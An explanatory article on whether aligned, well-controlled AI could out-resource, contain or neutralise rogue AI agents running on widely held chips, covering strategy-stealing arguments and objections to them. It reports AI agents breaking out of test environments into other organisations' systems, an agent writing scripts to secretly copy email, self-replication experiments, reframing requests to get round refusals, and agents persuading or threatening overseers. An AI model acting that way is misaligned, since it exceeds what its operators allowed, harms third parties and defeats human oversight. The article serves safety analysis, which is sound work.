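# Using aligned frontier AI against rogue agents on widely held hardware

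## Rogue agents, widely held chips and the AI meant to oppose them

A rogue agent is an AI agent that acts outside the control of any legitimate operator, either because no one controls it or because a criminal does. Such agents became a practical concern in 2026. By then, companies had published capable models that anyone with suitable chips can run, and agents belonging to the largest developers had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. One proposed response is for governments and frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of the day, to use their own AI systems to outgrow, contain or delete rogue agents. Governments and these companies have far more computing power ("compute") than a criminal or a rogue agent is likely to get.

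There is a small precedent for using AI against rogue agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share models. Hugging Face said its own AI had been integral to detecting and investigating the break-in, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. That AI was defending its owner's systems, whereas the larger proposal concerns agents that may be running anywhere, including on chips whose owners have never heard of the defender.

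### What an agent needs in order to keep running

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. The file does nothing until a computer loads it and uses it to calculate text, a process called inference. To turn the model into an agent, a developer adds a harness, an ordinary program that gives the model a goal, finds the commands in the model's text, runs them on a computer and returns the results so that the model can write the next command. An autonomous agent repeats this loop without a person approving each step.

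An agent therefore needs its weights, its harness, chips with enough memory, electricity and usually a network connection. If no sponsor pays for the chips and electricity, the agent must earn money to rent a machine or steal access to one. It also needs other machines it can move to, because an agent on a single machine ends when the owner wipes the disk. This is why so much research concerns self-replication, which *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself (weights, application code and runtime environment) on other machines without human supervision.

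*RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, splits the ability to replicate into four parts: acquiring resources, getting the weights out of the developer's control, starting copies on new compute, and persisting there. Its 201 tasks test these parts separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that is now old, had a better than even chance of success within ten tries in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. This is weaker evidence about replication as a whole than it seems, because an agent that fails at any one part cannot replicate.

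A rogue agent would not need much money to keep running. For *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) rented a single A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, for $1 to $2 an hour, and two models that run on one such chip copied themselves in their tests. At that price, running an agent would cost roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year, which a modest fraud could cover.

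A rogue agent mainly needs model weights and chips, and nobody can take back either once they are widely held. A company that serves a model only from its own computers can close a customer's account. But when a developer publishes the weights, making it an open-weight model, everyone who downloads the file has the whole model, and withdrawing it from a website does not remove those copies. The copies include the developer's safety training, but as Air and colleagues point out, fine-tuning, a short course of further training, can remove it. Without fine-tuning, the largest open-weight model they tested refused 77 of 124 attempts at the first break-in, but the researchers could often get round such refusals by describing the job as a hacking contest or a safety evaluation.

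Chips raise a similar difficulty. Widely held hardware means chips that can run capable models, that many parties own or rent, and that no one can practically recall. A recall would require a very large number of owners, under many governments, to surrender equipment that most of them use lawfully. Air and colleagues rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India for one experiment. Usable hardware may also include consumer devices. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reported that in October 2026 Anthropic researchers ran a Google model split across fifteen cheap Android television boxes, because no single box had enough memory. The arrangement is clumsy, but such boxes would be hard to trace because nobody keeps a register of them.

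### Three kinds of rogue agent

The right response depends on whose agent it is. RAND, an American research organisation, ran an exercise four times in which participants played senior US security officials during a global cyberattack of uncertain origin. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports that participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent.

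A criminal-run agent serves a person who uses it to steal, extort or sabotage. Police can look for that person, but an arrest does not by itself stop the program. As of December 2026, such attacks are well documented and probably outnumber all others. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* calls agent attacks with a human mastermind "much more common" than those without one. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, said in The Herald's *Anthropic warns of AI 'worms' spreading across smart gadgets* (2026) that the biggest current threat is people using AI to improve their hacking, which is happening "at scale". Some cases are hard to classify. Furze (2026), in *Rogue AI*, mentions an Asia-Pacific government that lost 2,500 personnel records to a swarm of open-source agents. That attack counts as criminal-run if somebody launched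 the swarm to get the records, as seems likely.

A slipped agent has a legitimate operator but has gone beyond what the operator authorised. Several such cases have also been documented. Besides the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers kept finding outside websites where agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had gathered. Analysts in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* put the summer's incidents at Level 2 on a five-level scale of loss of control that starts at Level 0.

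Furze does not accept the word "rogue" for these cases, and OpenAI's own account gives him some support. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the company called the agents' actions an unintended byproduct of their attempts to solve a test. The definition used here is based on control, so an agent can be rogue without wanting to be free. How far the agent got matters more in practice. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, lists breaking in and breaking out as things that have happened, and full escape as something that has not. If an agent's weights are still on the developer's servers, the developer can stop it by halting inference, provided the developer has noticed the problem and still controls those servers.

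A self-sustaining agent has no operator. It rents or steals the chips it runs on, copies itself to new machines and keeps running whether or not anyone wants it to. Police have no one to arrest, and no company can switch it off. As of December 2026, such agents remain hypothetical, and the evidence about them comes from laboratories, forecasts and fiction.

The laboratory evidence is the most substantial. In an experiment by Air and colleagues, an agent given a single prompt and no further human help broke into a server, copied its weights and harness there and started the copy. The copy then attacked the next server, and the chain continued for three hops in total. The researchers had built the target websites themselves, each with one simple flaw and no defences, and had told the agent where to find them. They think the main bottleneck is probably finding vulnerable machines with suitable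 chips on the open internet, which they did not test. The prompt also told the agent to replicate. The researchers cite the AI Security Institute, which had not seen any model try to replicate unprompted, although scores on its tests of this ability climbed from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

Anthropic's work on household devices has similar gaps. Finance.ua's *ШІ-моделі можуть навчитися самостійно поширюватися через телевізори та розумні пристрої* reports that one model completed the whole cycle of spreading, but on emulated devices that required no login, and the model itself ran on a separate server. According to Centrum.cz, Anthropic concedes that it has not publicly shown a replicator spreading among real consumer devices in ordinary use. An expert cited in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* objected that copying a full language model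 is nothing like copying a small worm, and thought the most powerful models were currently too demanding to replicate.

Forecasts go well beyond this. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines. When outages hit several American companies and the aviation authority in November, a cabinet secretary passed on a suggestion that superintelligence was to blame. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators found ordinary causes, including a router installation and a software bug. An earlier scenario, Ånestrand's (2025) *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, has already missed its date. It imagined about 100,000 rogue instances by November 2026, but Sourbut was still calling full escape hypothetical in October. The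 scenario could still happen later, and the AI Security Institute's trends report gives a reason to think ahead, because it warns that the consequences of autonomous replication could range from a minor annoyance to costly cyberattacks and may be especially difficult to reverse.

One kind of rogue agent can also turn into another. A criminal's agent becomes a self-sustaining one once its owner can no longer stop it. Most of the rogue agents in Ånestrand's scenario earn money, and most of those pay it into the accounts of the people who launched them, even though nobody controls them any longer.

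### Out-resourcing, containing and neutralising

People who speak of "beating" rogue agents with superior AI may have any of three results in mind.

Out-resourcing rogue agents means holding and using so much more compute, money and labour than they do that their share of influence stays small. However many rogue agents exist, success requires that their share of the world's compute and income is small and does not grow, and that they gain no outsized influence by other means.

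Containing rogue agents means stopping them from spreading or from doing serious harm, without removing them all. A defender who claims to have contained them should say which of the two is meant. Spread is contained if the number of machines running rogue agents has stopped rising, and harm is contained if damage stays below a level the defender set in advance. Repairing the software flaw through which an agent travels may stop its spread but leave every existing copy running.

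Neutralising requires more, because the agents must be removed from the machines they run on or made unable to act. It succeeds when no working copy remains and none returns. If the model has been published, nobody can guarantee that none will return, since anyone who has the file can launch a new agent. A sensible test therefore specifies which agents must be removed and how long to monitor afterwards. The tools are also uncertain. Vermeer, of RAND, discusses "hunter/killer AI", a program that would seek out a rogue AI on infected systems and delete it, but calls the idea speculative.

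Suppose the world has a million chips that can run a capable agent, and the defender holds 99% of them. Other people hold the remaining 10,000. A criminal needs only one to run an agent that breaks into hospitals and encrypts their records for ransom. If that chip is in a country that will not let the defender in, the agent keeps running and the hospitals still cannot read their records, even though the defender has far more compute than the criminal. Conversely, a police force with almost no compute can stop an agent by unplugging the only server it runs on.

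Ånestrand's scenario has the same structure on a larger scale. Leading AI companies help governments suppress rogue agents, starting with the most harmful, and shut many down. But removing all of them would mean closing most data centres, which no government could accept, so the number of rogue agents keeps rising. The scenario is fiction and isn't evidence of what would happen, but it does show how a defender could be far stronger than its opponents and limit some of the damage, yet still fail to stop the spread.

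### Aligned systems and well-controlled systems

The defending AI, meaning whatever systems a developer, company or state uses against rogue agents, must itself be safe, which can mean either aligned or well controlled. An aligned system has goals that match what its legitimate principals intend, including when no one is checking. RAND testimony quoted in The Washington Times (2025) describes a misaligned system as one that operates in ways inconsistent with the intentions of its designers or operators. Outside safeguards keep a well-controlled system within set limits, whatever its goals are. These safeguards include an isolated network, permissions that cover only the task, a monitor that reads every command, and a person who must approve any irreversible action.

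A model can be controlled without being aligned, or aligned without being controlled. A misaligned model that is well contained may do no damage for years, and an aligned one might need no containment if anyone could be sure it was aligned. Control is easier to test, because engineers can attack their own safeguards and see which ones fail. Alignment concerns what a system would do unobserved, and developers cannot always explain even the behaviour they observe. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI disclosed in November 2026 that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspected a side effect of training against prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads), but said it was uncertain.

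The July attack on Hugging Face shows what can happen when safety depends on a single safeguard. Furze writes that OpenAI had relaxed some of the usual safeguards to measure what its models could do, and relied on an isolated environment instead. Once the isolation failed, any remaining restraint had to come from the models' own goals, and it was not enough. Qinghua Lu, a member of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, has called for safeguards that cover "both the AI itself and the system around it". Covering both is harder for a defending AI than for most uses, because hunting an agent on a stranger's computer takes the defender outside the environment its operator controls.

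The question, then, is whether developers and governments can use aligned, well-controlled AI to out-resource, contain or neutralise rogue agents on hardware that they do not own and cannot recall. Supporters and critics of the proposal part on five points:

- how large the defenders' advantage in compute really is, and how much of it they could spare;
- whether they can get access, lawfully and technically, to other people's machines;
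- whether they can find and remove copies faster than new ones appear;
- how well aligned the defending AI would have to be;
- what new dangers come from delegating containment to it.

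## The case that superior resources would be enough

In a contest for influence, the side that starts with most of the resources should finish with most of the influence. If that holds for AI, governments and developers need only ensure that the great majority of compute runs systems that do what their operators intend, and don't have to outwit every rogue agent. Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, proved a version of this idea for a simple class of games. Other researchers have argued that something similar holds in the real world.

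### A theorem about majorities

Taylor's *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* describes games in which n players divide a fixed prize. Each player i chooses an action aᵢ and receives a share fᵢ(X, a₁, …, aₙ), which can depend on everyone's actions and on some fact X that the players do not know, such as which technology will matter most. No share can be negative and the shares always add up to 1, hence the name "unit-sum".

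Taylor also assumes that the game is symmetric, meaning that if two players swapped actions, they would swap shares. Here, each player can stand for one equal unit of resources, so a company with half the world's chips makes up half the players. Players can form a coalition, which has a policy for choosing what all its members do. A policy is a rule that may involve chance.

Small coalitions have no general protection. In one example game, every player names a number from 1 to 100, and those who name the most popular number split the prize equally. A coalition with more than half the players can pick a number at random and have every member name it, which makes it certain to be the most popular. Each outsider has a 1 in 100 chance of naming the same number, so the outsiders together can expect at most 1% of the prize. With more numbers to choose from, they can expect even less.

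A large majority, by contrast, can secure a large expected share in any symmetric game if it knows the policies that the other coalitions will follow. For any whole number k greater than 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players then has a policy that gives it an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever X turns out to be. With k = 100, a coalition with 99% of the players can expect at least 99% of the prize.

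Taylor proves this by having the majority copy its opponents. He treats everyone outside the majority as one opposing group, containing at most 1/k of the players. The majority forms k − 1 groups of the same size as the opposing group, and any members left over do as they like. Each of these groups follows the opponents' policy, independently of the others. Because the game is symmetric and all k groups have the same size and policy, each expects the same share. Those shares cannot add up to more than 1, so the opponents expect at most 1/k and the majority expects the rest.

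The majority doesn't have to work out which action is best, because if the opponents have guessed X well, every group that copies them shares the benefit. Copying also works when the opponents have spies. Taylor notes that a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, and in the number-naming game a single spy who learned the majority's secret number would spoil its plan. The copying groups share no common secret, and each needs only as much private coordination as the opponents have.

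A slim majority gets a weaker guarantee, as in this game adapted from one by a reader of Taylor's post. Five players start with 20 cents each and pick red or blue. Everyone in the larger colour group pays 10 cents to everyone in the smaller one. Two allies who always pick different colours end up with at least 50 cents between them, however the other three choose. The other three started with 60 cents between them and can now get no more than 50, exactly the amount Taylor's theorem guarantees them. So a defender with 60% of the world's resources could lose part of its share to a well-coordinated minority, while one with 99% has little to fear from this kind of trick.

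Taylor called the theorem good news for anyone who expects a large majority of powerful AI systems to be aligned with human values. But it assumes a fixed prize, so it doesn't cover opponents who can gain by threatening destruction. Another difficulty, which Taylor raised herself, is that the best way to gain resources in the real world depends on an agent's circumstances. If an agent profits from a flaw in one bank's software, its strategy is useless to anyone without access to that bank. The majority would have to copy the opponent's general method of turning circumstances into a plan, and Taylor left open how anyone could do that.

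### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano discussed this argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). If unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%, the humans can form 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans as a whole can expect 99% of the total influence.

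All players in Taylor's game have the same moves, but in reality a pension fund and an unaligned AI do not. Christiano addresses this difference by assuming that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of "flexible influence".

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from the mathematics of board games. In some games an extra move can never hurt, and mathematicians use that fact to show that the second player cannot have a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy, so both players would win, which is impossible. In Christiano's argument, as in these games, "stealing" a strategy means using the same one.

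Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to use it for. Money, spare compute and control of a company are flexible in this sense, while a factory that can make only one product is much less so. Flexibility matters because an unaligned AI may know exactly what it wants, whereas people have not settled what they want in the long run. The assumption therefore requires that a good plan for reaching a fixed goal can be turned into a good plan for keeping options open. When another researcher, Wei Dai, asked what instruction a person would give an AI under this scheme, Christiano rejected "Start a car company" as too narrow. He had in mind an instruction to make money and then ensure that the person stays in control of the company and its profits.

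A self-sustaining agent might earn money by trading and spend the profits on more chips. If 99 aligned systems, each with the same budget as the agent, do the same, the agent grows no faster than they do and its share of the total stays at 1%. If it finds a better way to trade, the aligned systems can search for one by the same procedure. They don't need to see the agent's method if they are as capable as it is.

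The main reason to think the assumption roughly right is that most routes to long-term influence pass through things that are useful to almost anyone, and an aligned AI can look for them as well as an unaligned one. Christiano calls the assumption a good approximation, not strictly true, and goes through ways it can fail. One is that people may care less about the distant future than an unaligned AI does, and so spend resources that it would save. He thinks this may give unaligned AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. The approximation still holds after a one-time loss, because a share that falls from 99% to 95% is still an overwhelming majority, but it would fail if the advantage compounded every year.

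Christiano adds that a majority can stop a minority instead of copying it. Societies usually respond to a gang by passing laws, freezing its accounts and arresting its members, rather than by copying its methods. If the 99% can agree to do the same to a rogue agent, they might expect more than 99% of the influence, much as the majority in the number-naming game takes nearly everything. But stopping an agent requires finding it and reaching its machine, which the defender doesn't need to do if it only copies the agent's strategy with more resources.

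Dai also objected to the word "assumption". He suggested that Christiano was really proposing a goal, which was to do the technical work that would make the statement true. Dai argued that this goal is worth pursuing only if achieving it would secure most of what people want and is not too hard. Otherwise, he said, it might be better to seek an advantage large enough to prevent unaligned AI from arising, or to get the world's governments to act together. Christiano replied that he had meant the phrase as a premise for other arguments, and agreed that the research goal needed a better name. To meet this goal against rogue agents, defenders would need AI that is as good at acquiring and protecting resources as any AI a criminal can download, and that leaves what it acquires under human control.

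*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* starts from the premise that humanity currently has all the power, meaning flexible influence over the future. In an AI takeover, AI systems end up with roughly all of it. Since people presumably do not want to give power away, they can lose it only by making a mistake they cannot reverse. Those who expect defeat therefore have the burden of showing what that mistake would be. Publishing a model's weights could be such a mistake, because no one can take them back. However, a single published model transfers little power as long as everybody else has models at least as good and far more chips to run them on.

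### Relative power

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard University who also works at OpenAI, makes the case without game theory. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, written in a personal capacity, Barak (2025) argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. His example is Kim Jong Un, whom he considers one of the most "misaligned" people who ever lived. North Korea has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. A country with that arsenal might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today North Korea is a pariah that ranks 178th in income per person. Barak concludes that the damage an unaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. He writes that "we'd be doomed" if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy humanity.

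Barak treats intelligence as roughly measurable in units of compute. Some compute goes to attackers, some to defenders, and some to neutral purposes such as making money. The present order lasts because societies spend more on policing and other defence than criminals, terrorists and rogue states spend on attack. AI makes each unit of resources more effective for both sides. Barak expects the same equilibrium to hold if defending intelligence continues to dominate attacking intelligence.

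Defenders keep the upper hand as long as D > rA, where D is the defenders' compute, A is the attackers' compute, and r is the number of units of defence needed to offset one unit of attack. Barak accepts that AI may change r but insists that r is finite. With 99 units of compute against 1, defenders would keep the upper hand for any r below 99.

However, compute in neutral use does not count towards D. If attackers hold 1% of the world's compute, defenders use 5%, and the remaining 94% is used to write advertisements and answer customers' questions, the ratio is 5 to 1. The defenders would then lose if r were above 5, despite their allies' much larger reserves. Barak's remedy is to always spend a fixed and sufficiently high fraction of compute on safety research, monitoring and mitigation, instead of using AI first for safety and only afterwards for productivity.

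He gives several reasons to expect r to be manageable. One is that very large attacks may be disproportionately harder to carry out than small ones. He thinks killing a thousand people in a single terrorist attack is much harder than killing the same number in many smaller attacks. Another is that attackers may not be short of intelligence. He finds that in cases like Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001 and 7 October 2023, better intelligence would often have helped the defenders most. He adds that many such attacks might never have happened if the attackers had predicted the results better, because the attacks seldom advanced their aims.

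This last point is less reassuring about rogue agents than about governments or armies. Barak's attackers misjudged how to get the political results they wanted, whereas a ransomware agent seeks payment, and better calculation would help it choose hospitals that are likely to pay. His point about defenders applies more readily, since AI that finds a software flaw can help the owner repair it before anyone exploits it.

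Barak also rejects the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that civilisation will by default be devastated once technology reaches a certain level. If aligned superintelligent systems dominate unaligned ones, Barak expects them to discover dangerous technologies first, giving people time to prepare. He adds that Bostrom's argument relied on governments having little capacity for prevention, whereas they imposed harsh restrictions quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic. Early warning is useful, but the defence must also be affordable and ready before the attackers catch up. Some critics of the post doubted that this would be true of every dangerous technology.

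In his replies, Barak explained that he wants a lopsided contest, with a ratio like that between the United States and North Korea rather than the nuclear ratio between the United States and Russia. When critics raised the possibility of engineered disease, he imagined 50 expert biologists trying to cause as much damage as possible against 5,000 trying to foresee and prevent it. He thought the 5,000 would have "a good shot". Even with this 100 to 1 advantage, close to Christiano's 99 to 1, he offered good odds rather than a guarantee.

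Even Barak, one of the view's strongest supporters, thinks that more is needed than owning more chips. In a later essay he set out two conditions for coping with a world that contains some bad AIs. The vast majority of the compute used for inference must run AIs that are faithful and obedient to responsible actors, and people must also work to tilt the balance from attack towards defence, such as by strengthening computer security and vaccine development before others use AI for attacks.

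North Korea is also an example of containment without removal. Other countries have kept it poor and isolated, but it still has its bombs and its government. A world that met Barak's conditions could likewise have many rogue agents and suffer steady fraud and extortion. He says unaligned superintelligence could still cause massive harm, but claims that no level of intelligence means doom regardless of what the rest of the world has.

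Defenders might find such agents more easily than it first seems, if Barak is right about detection. He points out that an attacker who makes a hundred harmful requests needs only one to succeed if the model's only safeguard is refusal, but must escape notice all hundred times if the provider watches for suspicious use. Barak has in mind customers of an AI service, and a criminal with a downloaded model has no provider watching the queries. Still, the agent must act outside its own machine to earn money or spread, and every break-in, rental and payment gives somebody else a chance to notice it.

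### A careful developer with a lead

Christiano and Barak say little about how a company would use its advantage. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagines a leading developer called Magma. Magma has good reason to think that within a year it can build "transformative" AI, meaning systems that could together automate most scientific and technological work. It has six months to two years to prepare before there is much chance of anyone else deploying such systems.

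Magma may cause the catastrophe itself if it deploys a powerful system that turns out to be misaligned, which Karnofsky calls "action risk". If it holds back, a less careful company may deploy a dangerous system instead, which he calls "inaction risk". Free access to the internet might be enough for a misaligned system to exploit security holes and copy itself until its copies rivalled humanity in number. Magma therefore aims to build aligned systems and use them to protect everyone else from less careful developers.

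Part of this protection is technical. Aligned systems could find and repair software flaws before misaligned ones exploit them, and Magma could give companies and governments tools to spot dangerous activity by AI systems or by people using them. In a modest real example, Hugging Face used its own AI to investigate the July 2026 attack, though the investigation came after the break-in.

If aligned systems work throughout the economy, a misaligned system that wants money or influence must compete with them for it. Karnofsky thinks this would lower its chance of success and perhaps discourage it from trying. This competition puts strategy-stealing into practice, and it should slow the growth of agents that earn their money honestly. It is less likely to cut off their income completely, because an agent on one rented chip costs so little to run. An agent that steals its compute does not need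 customers.

Karnofsky considers it crucial that the safe systems, together with the people and resources behind them, are at least as powerful in aggregate as the less safe systems that others might deploy. This is a much lower bar than the dominance Barak requires, but Karnofsky also expects less from meeting it. He expects the required level to keep moving, and hopes that defence will hold off the danger long enough for Magma to build a more capable system that is also safe, which can then support another round of defence. His scheme would fail if careful developers fell behind in any round, even if they had led in all the earlier ones.

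Karnofsky also describes more forceful uses. Magma might work with a government or an international body that regulates AI, and supply systems that detect violations, accumulate resources or serve military purposes. The goal would be to stop people anywhere from deploying dangerous AI. Such systems could do more against rogue agents than repairs and competition, but he warns that they raise many concerns of their own.

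A private company would have no obvious right to police its competitors. In Karnofsky's (2022) *nearcast based deployment problem analysis*, Magma works alongside a monitoring body called IAIA. IAIA might be a non-profit, which would need each company's permission, or a regulator with legal backing. It would check that developers of potentially transformative AI have good security, and share useful safety information while withholding some material from incautious actors. Better security would mean fewer stolen models and so fewer new rogue agents, but it would not affect models that developers had deliberately published.

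Karnofsky's argument depends on compute, but it also assumes that the leading developer is careful, that it leads by enough to build safe systems in time, and that other organisations accept its help. He judged the overall risk from misaligned AI to be serious but not inevitable.

### Policing from secure data centres

AI safety researchers have discussed a more direct version of the proposal online. It starts from the number of chips that a dangerous system needs. If such a system needs a thousand or more, governments can probably track every data centre large enough to run it. Tracking becomes harder if the system needs only about a hundred. If it needs about ten, almost any room in a developed country could hide the hardware, and inspectors could no longer hope to find it all.

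At that point the next line of defence would be larger and more capable AI systems, very well aligned and carefully monitored, running in big, secure data centres. They would enforce the law against smaller rogue systems and any people who helped them, and limit the damage they caused. The police systems would be better as well as more numerous, since hardware that fits in a back room cannot run the largest models. The operators of the police systems would also know exactly where those systems were running and could switch them off.

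Participants in the discussion thought the best models of the day needed a cluster of about 128 data-centre chips. Since then, two of the models that Air and colleagues tested have copied themselves while running on a single chip. Governments can no longer rely on tracking hardware for agents of that modest ability. They may still be able to do so for much more capable systems, though improvements in chips and software steadily reduce the hardware that any given ability requires.

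One participant tried to avoid the need for aligned police. He suggested dividing the work into thousands of small tasks and giving each to an AI that sees nothing else. One system might look for rogue activity in a single stream of data, while another supervised a single drone assembly line. Each would lose its memory when its task ended. Other AIs would check the output for signs of betrayal, and people would review the evidence. No system would know enough about the whole operation to turn it against its owners.

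A software engineer who had led work on large systems made of many small components doubted that policing could be divided the same way. Assembling a known product might split neatly into separate tasks, but the engineer thought law enforcement needed too much flexibility for that. A rogue system more intelligent than its human opponents might learn where the divided system was predictably weak, and the designers might not discover the weakness until their system had failed to catch something. The engineer preferred to rely on alignment, and concluded that researchers must solve it well enough before cheaper hardware makes the police necessary.

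## The case that superior resources would not be enough

Governments and developers could own nearly all the world's compute and still fail to protect people from a rogue agent, because attack may take far fewer resources than defence, and a defender may be unwilling or forbidden to use what it has. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes this case about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.

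The abstract of Byrnes's *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) gives four reasons why powerful, well-behaved AGIs would often fail to stop out-of-control ones. Attackers may have an inherent advantage. People may not trust a good AGI enough to give it the means of defence. The defenders may run short of resources. The only reliable defence may be to stop anyone from building the dangerous system. According to the abstract, better cybersecurity, global coordination and more resilient societies are unlikely to solve these problems.

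Byrnes has in mind systems much more capable than the agents that have escaped so far. His argument therefore applies less to a ransomware agent running on one rented chip than to what such agents might become.

### Owners who hold their AI back

Suppose a defending AI finds copies of a rogue agent on 40,000 computers in thirty countries. To delete them, it would have to break into those computers, and the defending AI's owner has good reasons not to allow that. A mistake could shut down a hospital, and the owner can't be certain that the AI will stop once the rogue agent is gone. Breaking into a stranger's computer is also a crime in many countries.

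*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* concludes from the legal problem that the "good AI" might not be allowed to stop the bad one. If a defending AI does what its controllers intend, and those controllers are people and companies who must obey the law, the AI cannot in practice act outside the law. If it did so anyway, the public might turn against it and whoever had sent it. The law is a weaker obstacle than a physical limit, because a government can change it or authorise an exception. But one government's permission does not cover computers in another country.

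Wei Dai raised a deeper version of the trust problem in his exchange with Christiano. A "corrigible" AI lets people correct it and respects what they want now, even when they are mistaken. Dai argued that such an AI will do worse than one that pursues people's real interests with all its ability, especially when unaligned systems can exploit human errors. One common error is failing to understand a subtle strategy, which makes an owner unlikely to approve it.

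Christiano replied that the AI should follow what its users would want on reflection. Dai suspected him of using two meanings of "preferences": narrow ones when arguing that the AI would be safe, and much broader ones when arguing that it could compete. The same difficulty arises when using AI against rogue agents. An owner can check an AI that may only delete one named file from one named server, but a rogue agent will easily avoid it. An AI told to "stop the agent by whatever lawful means work best" has a better chance, but its owner has to trust it much more.

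The need to act early makes all this harder. Few people will object to trying to stop a rogue agent that has attacked a hospital, but a defender who acts before anyone has launched the agent would be acting against people who have so far done nothing wrong, because of a forecast.

### Moves that a majority cannot copy

According to the strategy-stealing assumption, people with 99% of the world's resources can do whatever an unaligned AI does, on a larger scale. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* tests this with a hypothetical hedge fund that holds 90% of all wealth and expects to keep its share by copying its competitors. The fund could fail because it can't work out what a competitor is doing, for example if the competitor keeps its methods secret. It could also fail because it understands the method but can't carry it out.

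One reader of Christiano's post compared the problem to a duel. If the winning strategy is to shoot first, the slower gunman learns nothing useful by watching it work. Another reader objected that the majority only needs an equally good strategy and does not have to copy its opponent's afterward. That is a fair reading of Christiano, but the majority can't strike first against a rogue agent it has not noticed, and an agent that expects to lose an open fight will hide until it is ready.

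Christiano himself listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. Four of them matter most against a small opponent with no scruples.

People need air, food and a working immune system, while an AI needs chips and electricity. A pathogen or a poisoned water supply would therefore harm people but not rogue AIs, and people could not retaliate in kind. Aligned AIs could survive such an attack and keep managing their owners' property, but that would not fully solve the problem, because the owners have to be alive to decide what they want done with it.

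For now this asymmetry is smaller than it looks, because rogue agents depend on people too. Somebody has to run the power stations and replace failed disks, so an agent that killed enough people would soon stop running. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) describes an AI that threatens humanity's existence and assumes it can survive and function without human maintainers. No known agent can do this. Criminals are vulnerable too, and most of them want to survive to profit from their crimes. The danger is greater from a terrorist who doesn't expect to survive, or from an agent that doesn't understand how much it depends on people.

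A rogue agent can persuade an employee to reveal a password, or convince a government that it is harmless. The defenders can try persuasion too, but a self-sustaining agent has no staff to bribe or voters to win over. If a criminal runs the agent, police can offer the criminal's accomplices a deal.

Persuasion also threatens the majority's share of resources. Christiano worried about people giving their resources to an unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time". The agent's share would then grow without any break-ins, and the people who lost out may never realise it. The majority cannot rely on persuading the agent in return, since an AI with fixed goals may not be open to argument about what it should want.

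As a partial defence, RAND researchers have proposed requiring several people to agree before anyone can bypass an important safeguard. Suppose an agent can persuade one guard in ten. If three guards must all agree, and each decides independently, its chance falls to one in a thousand. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND proposal, calls this the stronger part of the work but leaves open whether the agent's chance can be made so small. One reason for doubt is that the guards may not be independent. They have probably had the same training and read the same news, so a story that fools one may also fool the others.

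**Threats in bargaining.** Taylor's theorem does not cover an agent that threatens to destroy part of the prize. Suppose an agent with 1% of the world's resources could wreck 30% of what everyone else owns, and people think there is a one in three chance that it would. Their expected loss would be about 10%, so handing over 5% would seem better, and would leave the agent six times as rich as before.

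The majority can't make the same threat, because it owns nearly everything that would be destroyed. It could threaten to delete the agent, but the agent probably expects that anyway. The usual reply is that the majority should refuse all such demands, so that nobody gains by making them. This works better for a single government than for thousands of separate victims. A hospital with encrypted records may prefer to pay, even if all hospitals would be safer if none ever paid. And an agent that doesn't care what happens to other people's property may carry out its threat even if it gains nothing by doing so.

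**Recklessness.** An agent that expects to be deleted has little to lose by attacking. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that such an agent might rationally prefer a small chance of taking over to certain defeat. It might also attack too early because it overestimates its strength, or because it has some smaller aim and has not considered the consequences.

A gamble with a 1% chance of success is attractive to a rogue agent that will otherwise soon be shut down. The majority would be foolish to take the same gamble because it already controls 99% of resources, but it has to survive every gamble that others take. If 100 reckless agents each make one attempt with an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

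Those odds are probably not as bad as they look, because attempts would seldom be independent and defenders would learn from early failures. A reckless agent that attacks while still weak reveals itself and gives people a warning that a patient agent would not. This helps only if the first attempts do limited damage.

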